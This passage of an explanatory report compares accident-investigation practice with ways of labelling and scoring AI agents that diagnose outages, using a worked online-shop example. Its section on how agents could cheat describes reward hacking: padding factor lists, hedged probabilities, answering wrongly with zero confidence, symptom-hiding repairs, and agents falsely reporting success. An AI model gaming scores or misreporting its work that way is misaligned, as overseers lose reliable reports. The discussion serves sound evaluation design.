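| | ATSB | US board | Annex 13 | NHS England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factors** | Contributing factors, and others that increased risk | Probable cause, often with contributing factors | Causes, contributing factors or both | Contributory factors across the work system |
| **Evidence** | A table for each key finding, reflected in the report | Set out in the report | Set out in the report | Records, conversations with staff, everyday work |
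| **Confidence** | More than 66% | "Probable", with no fixed figure | Words such as "likely" when not certain | No set threshold |
| **Links** | Each factor tested against the accident or another factor | Explained in prose | Explained in prose | Interactions between parts of the system |
| **Actions** | Safety issues, the response to them, recommendations | Recommendations | Recommendations | Safety actions and improvement plans |

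NHS reports often leave out the interactions. For *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety across England, interviewed its own investigators and teachers. They said most staff used the six-part framework superficially, sorting facts into separate "buckets" without working out how one affected another. They found excellent analysis in some reports, but others mostly retold what had happened. By July 2025, 21,952 staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 of them had completed it. The interview evidence is second-hand because HSSIB interviewed nobody outside its own organisation, but the interviewees read many such reports.

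### Whether the new findings work better

No published study seems to have given the same accident to several teams using the Australian tests and compared their findings. The ATSB's 2008 report defends the tests with arguments and cases, not measurements. The NHS framework also seems to lack such a study. In the earlier experiments, analysts agreed least about the links between factors, which is a reason to expect disagreement wherever investigators have to record links on a form.

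*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on recommendations. It compares seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one English mental-health trust. It scores each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions and grades each recommendation by how reliably it would prevent harm. The weakest grade, "administrative controls", covers remedies such as training and updated policies, which depend on people behaving differently.

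| | Root cause analysis | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Administrative controls | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Stronger recommendations | 10 (18%) | 15 (11%) |

The reports scored better, but the scoring tool came with the new framework and measures how well a report follows it. Reports earn credit on one question for avoiding counterfactual reasoning, presumably because the NHS wants to discourage remarks like "if the nurse had checked, the patient would have lived", which are easy to make in hindsight. The Australian test of influence requires counterfactual reasoning, so a report that followed the ATSB's method could lose points.

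The recommendations did not get stronger on average. The rise from 82% to 89% could easily be chance, and the number of stronger recommendations per report went up, from 1.4 to 2.1. But the trust completed far fewer of these investigations, 7 in the later year compared with 28 in the earlier one. If the seven earlier reports, which the researchers picked at random, were typical, full investigations produced about 40 stronger recommendations in the earlier year and 15 in the later one. The quicker kinds of review that the framework encourages, which the study didn't cover, may have made up some of the difference. The later reports were also all about homicides and other non-accidental deaths, while the earlier ones included a medication error and a case of worsening physical health.

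Weak recommendations are common where hospitals have kept the old method. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, graded 760 recommendations from 214 root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals and rated 82% weak, 15% medium and 2% strong. The English figure was also 82%, but the studies used different scales, so the match is a coincidence. The Hong Kong reports averaged 2.4 root causes each, so investigators were already free to name several, but most of the remedies were still training and education.

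Whether patients are any safer is unknown. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a 2025 study, concludes that current incident reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm. A government-funded evaluation of the NHS framework was still under way when HSSIB wrote its 2025 report.

### What a single cause is good for

CASA made the best case for simplicity in its comments on the ATSB's method. It argued that an agency that wants to publish complicated explanations should admit that they won't fit into a one-page press release or a few seconds of radio. The ATSB promised to explain its terms more clearly, which may help people who read the reports but not those who hear only the headline.

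Single causes are also easier to count. If every accident has only one, the shares add up to 100% and readers can see whether pilot error is rising. The Hong Kong reviewers could say that 30% of the root causes were failures to follow a policy or guideline, but that isn't the share of incidents involving such a failure. Counting incidents instead would fix this. The more serious problem is that longer investigations find more factors. The ATSB acknowledges that most of its investigations find no organisational problems, sometimes because the evidence or the budget ran out. So a count of organisational factors in its reports would partly measure how much it spent on each investigation. Single causes avoid this distortion, but their totals depend just as much on which cause the investigators prefer to name.

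Critics have also complained that an unranked list hides which causes mattered most. In September 1999 a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok after the captain cancelled a decision to abandon the landing. Young and colleagues argued in 2005 that the cancellation was the critical event and that the ATSB's report gave it too little weight. The ATSB replied that it was one of five crew actions that had contributed to the accident. The investigators could not find out why the captain had cancelled, but they traced the other four actions to fixable problems with procedures, training and the airline's risk assessment.

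A record could serve both statisticians and engineers if it kept the full list of factors and added a field for one factor chosen by a written rule, such as "the last action that could have prevented the accident". Statisticians could count that field, and engineers could work from the list. The ATSB refuses to rank factors because it expects people to read the top one as the culprit, and after a plane crash they surely would. Benchmark developers face less risk, since a label for a failed AI run is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

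## One outage scored under different kinds of label

Two developers may prefer different diagnostic agents if one labels each failure with a list of factors and the other labels it with a single cause. Suppose two agents investigate the online shop's outage. Agent A reports that the cache change caused it. Agent B lists the low connection limit as the first cause and the untested failover script as the second. Both agents name only real causes, since the shop would have stayed up if any one of the four factors had been absent. Neither mentions the silenced alert.

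| Kind of label | Agent A | Agent B | What the labeller has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, "cache change" | 1 | 0 | Which cause to prefer, and for whom |
| Answers of five responders | 60% | 20% | What several people say independently |
| Four contributing factors (F1) | 0.40 | 0.67 | Everything that had to be present |
| Path through the services (Edge F1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | Which service affected which, and when |
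| Map of the factors (Edge F1) | 0.57 | 0.75 | How each factor had its effect |
| Repair tested on the same traffic | Shop stays up | Shop stays up | How to rebuild the shop as it was that morning |
| Repair tested during a sale | Shop goes down | Shop stays up | Which other conditions are worth testing |

A wins three of these comparisons, B wins three, and they tie on one, although their answers never change.

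### One cause, five opinions or four factors

The single label takes the least work but gives B no credit for two true statements. Clark, Su and colleagues ran into this problem while building *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of 90 failures in live cloud systems. They call exact-match labels brittle because agents often gave correct diagnoses that didn't match the label's wording or category.

Now suppose five engineers who responded to the outage each name a root cause. Three say the cache change, one says the connection limit and one says the failover script. A matches 60% of them, and B's first answer matches 20%. A consensus ranking like MP-Bench's also counts B's second answer, but A still scores higher, 0.73 to 0.39. This label preserves the disagreement but depends on who was on duty. Five people from the database team might have split the other way. Because nobody chose the silenced alert,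 an agent that named it would score zero.

The third kind of label lists all four factors. *Precision* is the share of the agent's factors that are on the list, and *recall* is the share of the list that the agent named. *F1* is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A: 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

B: 2 × 1 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67

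B now scores higher because it found two factors and A found one. The comparison is fair only if both agents were asked to list every factor. A may have stopped at one because the task asked for "the root cause".

A list is also never quite complete. If B adds that nobody tested the new cache under heavy load, which is true and useful, its F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.57 because the labeller didn't think of that factor. Somebody should therefore review the factors that agents name but the list omits before counting them as wrong.

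### Following the trouble, or repairing it

A path label of the kind used for injected faults would be cache → database → website. A gives this path. B reports that the database and the failover script each brought down the website, so only one of its two links, database → website, is on the label, and its Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50. The silenced alert would not be on the label because the failure didn't pass through it.

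A map of the factors would have five links. The cache change, the connection limit and the silenced alert each lead to the refused connections, and the refused connections and the broken script each lead to the outage. Agent A gives two of these links and agent B gives three, so B scores higher. Two careful labellers could therefore both say they had labelled "the path" and still rank the agents differently.

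Path scores can also show more or less progress than other scores. When Lu and colleagues switched one of their agents from a Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of faults it located rose from 79% to 90%. But among the faults it located correctly, its average Edge F1, which measures how well it explained the spread of trouble from the source, rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

Path labels take a lot of work to check. Two reviewers accepted or rejected each of Lu and colleagues' 500 paths and agreed on 97.4% of them. Kappa was only 0.59, because each reviewer accepted about 97% of the paths and they would have agreed on most of them by chance. Clark and colleagues decided against path labels for SREGym because they considered drawing them laborious, error-prone and hard to scale.

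An intervention test needs a working copy of the shop and a repair from each agent, but no list or path. A's repair restores the old cache, which brings the peak back to 120 connections. B's repair raises the limit to 500 and fixes the script. Both repairs keep the shop up, so the test scores A and B the same.

The two repairs give different results if the developer also tests a morning when a sale doubles the number of shoppers. With A's repair, the old cache now needs 240 connections, but the database refuses any above 200, so the script crashes and the shop goes down again. With B's repair, the new cache needs 480 connections and the limit is 500, so the shop stays up. Whether this makes B the better agent depends on the job. The on-call engineer can carry out A's repair in a minute, while B's might take a week.

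### Agents that give probabilities

So far, each agent has simply named its causes. An agent could instead say how likely each cause is, which would show an engineer how far to trust it. Scoring such an answer takes a *proper scoring rule*, under which an agent gets its best expected score only by giving probabilities that match how often each answer turns out to be right. The most common one is the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors:

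Brier score = sum over options of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the labelled option and 0 for the others, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose A gives the cache change 90% and the limit and the script 5% each, while B gives them 10%, 45% and 45%. If the label is "cache change", the scores are:

A: (0.90 − 1)² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015

B: (0.10 − 1)² + 0.45² + 0.45² = 1.215

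Averaged over the five responders' answers, A scores 0.695 and B scores 0.935. A forecast that matched the responders' split of 60%, 20% and 20% would score 0.56, the best possible average. A does slightly worse because it gave its answer a higher probability than the share of responders who chose it.

These probabilities have to add up to 100%, which again assumes that only one cause is right. The alternative is to ask, for each factor separately, whether the shop would have stayed up without it. The answer is yes for all four. If A assigns 90% to the cache change and 10% to each of the others, its average squared error is 0.61. If B assigns 90% each to the limit and the script and 40% to each of the other two, its error is 0.19. The order has reversed again, this time only because the question changed.

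### When the evidence does not decide

If the failover script's log has expired, the records may not show whether the script crashed or never started. An agent that guesses has some chance of matching the label, while one that correctly says the cause can't be determined usually scores zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how this affects a ranking in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters wrong but still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They propose giving partial credit for declining and stating the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adapt to it.

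*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule in a form that is easy to work with. The developer picks a threshold, say 0.85. A correct answer then earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score for answering is

probability of being right − threshold

so an agent that is right 90% of the time in such cases gains 0.05 by answering, and one that is right 60% of the time loses 0.25. A high threshold suits an agent that can restart servers by itself. A low one suits an agent that only suggests where to look.

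An agent that doesn't know the cause should score 0 if the records were sufficient to identify it. If they weren't, "the evidence does not decide" is the correct diagnosis and deserves full marks, so the labels have to identify these cases. Developers can create some by deleting the decisive log from a failure that agents can solve. Similarly, the training of *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small model that picks among options, includes some questions with an option to abstain, which the model should choose exactly when the correct answer is missing.

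None of this helps when the label is wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that under any scoring scheme, a model that rightly declines to answer a flawed question still scores worse than one that repeats the labeller's mistake. It also recommends publishing the share of questions a model declined alongside the quality of its probabilities on the rest. Otherwise an agent could look well calibrated by answering only the easy questions.

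### How an agent could cheat

An agent can raise any of these scores without getting better at diagnosing failures, and an agent trained on one of them will probably learn how. It could blame the latest change every time if it is scored against the single label, or learn what responders like to say if it is scored against the responders' answers.

When the label is a list of factors, an agent can try to match it by naming every possible suspect. F1 is meant to prevent this, but it is lenient. An agent that lists 12 suspects, including the four real factors, gets 0.50 and beats A, which named one factor and was right. With eight suspects it ties with B, though an engineer would rather have B's answer. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, experts therefore rated the clutter in a diagnosis separately from whether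 it found the defect. SREGym's LLM judge answers nine yes-or-no questions, some of them about whether the diagnosis blames too much or too little. The questions fall into three groups, and a diagnosis that fails every question in any one group can't pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, agreement between the judge and a human expert had a kappa of 0.90.

An agent can use the same trick when the label is a path, by copying the diagram of which services call each other and presenting it as the route the fault took.

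An agent that answers in probabilities can hedge. Without opening a log, it could give each of the four factors 25% and get a Brier score of 0.75 whichever factor a responder names. That is better than B's 0.935, because B was badly wrong about what the responders would say. The scoring rule is working as intended, but a developer who looked only at the scores would choose the agent that did not investigate. Publishing the score of an even guess alongside the others would at least make this visible. On the separate yes-or-no questions, an agent that answers "yes, 100%" to all four gets a perfect score, so the list also needs decoys, such as a new font that went live the same morning and did not contribute to the outage.

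The problem is worse if the agent writes its own answer and then rates its confidence in it, because it can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and rating it 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small language model on the Brier score alone and saw this happen. Its accuracy on easy math problems was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% for the same model trained only to be correct. Under rewards with this kind of loophole, a model may reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

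They fixed it by adding a reward for correct answers. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports p honestly, then its expected reward is

p − k × p × (1 − p)

where k is the weight on the Brier penalty. With k = 1 this comes to p², which is never negative, so trying always pays, and accuracy was back at 95.3%. With k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. On the hardest questions in a reading test, accuracy fell to 10%, compared with 21% for the model trained only to be correct.

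A repair can hide the symptom without fixing the cause. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) had models investigate faults in small simulated gene networks. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but correctly identified the fault in only 55% of them, since changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for the real fault. A repair may also last only until the test is over. *Incident-Arena* (2026) used a process that reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success after a quick check made before the fault returned. Automatic checks on the system itself caught all 11 false reports.

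SREGym checks both that the system has recovered and that the original fault is gone, to catch repairs that only hide symptoms. This works when the developers put in one fault. In the shop, someone would first have to decide which of the four factors was "the fault", so the second check would again depend on a single label. If they chose the cache change, B's repair would fail because the new cache is still there, although the shop is up and would survive a sale. Testing repairs under several kinds of traffic avoids this problem but requires more runs.

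### A record that combines the designs

A developer doesn't have to choose one design in advance, because a single record can hold the material for all of them. Canale and Soulis suggest something similar on a smaller scale. They say that a study of why agents fail needs attribution labels as well as their replay scores, and that the two can go on the same runs. For the shop, the central part of the record might look like this:

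| Factor | What it affected | Evidence | Confidence | What people could know beforehand | Shop with only this changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache change | Load on the database | Release log; peak rose from 120 to 240 | 95% | A load test would have shown it | Stayed up |
| Limit of 200 connections | Refused connections | Database log | 99% | Visible in the settings | Stayed up at 500 |
| Silenced alert | Nobody undid the change in time | Alert settings; no message sent | 70% | Looked harmless after many false alarms | Stayed up, if the engineer reacts |
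| Untested failover script | No standby database | Crash message | 95% | Only by running it | Stayed up |
| New font (decoy) | Nothing | Released the same morning | 1% | – | Went down |

The confidence column gives the probability that each factor made a difference. Among the four real factors, it is lowest for the alert, because the alert's effect depends on a person. A program can switch the alert back on, but the test has to assume that the engineer would have seen it and acted within minutes. The entries on what people could have known should come from colleagues who saw only the records from before the outage.

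The record also needs the five responders' answers, their reasons, and the question they were answering. Answers to "What should we undo first?" and "What should we fix this quarter?" belong in separate fields. The record should also distinguish factors that lack evidence from those that investigators have ruled out, as the accident agencies' reports do.

The label format should also allow for causes that nobody anticipated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 25 failed Magentic-One runs in which a content filter blocked a message and the experimenters' own script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The existing labels attribute 4 of these failures to the Orchestrator and 21 to another agent, because the format only allows an agent to be named as the cause.

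Labellers may need prompting to consider such causes. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 50 failed runs by cause, with a defect in the benchmark itself as one option. On a first reading it found 5% of the benchmark defects. When prompted to look at evidence it hadn't examined, it found half of them, with no false alarms.

With a record like this, a developer can calculate every score in the first table and see whether the ranking depends on the kind of label. The ranking of A and B does, so the developer has to decide what the agent is for.

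### What the record would cost

A single label took about half an hour in Who&When and slightly longer in LongRCA. The MP-Bench experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* also explained their choices, and each spent 31 minutes on a long run and 14 on a short one.

For a full record, some of the work has a published price and the rest is a guess:

| Work on one failure | Basis | Minutes |
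|---|---|---|
| Three people list the factors and give reasons | MP-Bench, 31 minutes each | 93 |
| They review each other's reasons | Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round took 15 hours for every 26 in the first | 54 |
| One person gathers evidence for four factors | Guess, 10 minutes each | 40 |
| Two people judge what was knowable from earlier records | Guess, 15 minutes each | 30 |
| Total | | 217 |

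That is about 3.6 hours, or seven times as long as a single label. A benchmark of 200 failures would take roughly 720 hours instead of 100. If experts charged $100 an hour, that would be $72,000 instead of $10,000. Real outages would take longer, since somebody has to talk to the people involved. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* used only 12 incidents, partly because it took so much work to find the true cause of each one by hand. The estimate also leaves out building a copy of the system for the interventions, which for the shop could easily cost more than all the labelling, though the test runs would be cheap afterwards.

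Language models could draft parts of the record cheaply. Raj and colleagues' best method costs $3.43 per record with Claude Opus 4.8 on one set of long runs. But on their own 50 runs, the same method and model reach an F1 of only 0.61, and annotators who start from a draft tend to keep its contents. Using models to collect log entries is probably safer than using them to propose causes.

A developer with 100 hours could spend half on single labels for 100 failures and half on full records for about 14 more. Fourteen records are enough to notice if the ranking of two agents often changes with the kind of label, as it does for the shop, but too few to measure a small difference between the agents.

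### When one label is enough

A single label is enough when the question has a single answer. There is usually one answer to which release the on-call engineer should undo first. There is also one answer to which component the experimenters broke, if they broke only one in an otherwise healthy system and confirmed that this caused the failure.

A single label can also be enough for comparing two versions of the same agent, if they give the same kind of answer and one is clearly ahead. In LongRCA, swapping one student's labels for another's never changed the winner, which led by about six points. A and B are harder to compare because one looks for what changed and the other for what was weak, so with a single label, the agent that shares the labeller's habit scores higher. If the same agent wins on the full records however the developer scores them, single labels will probably be enough for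 the rest.
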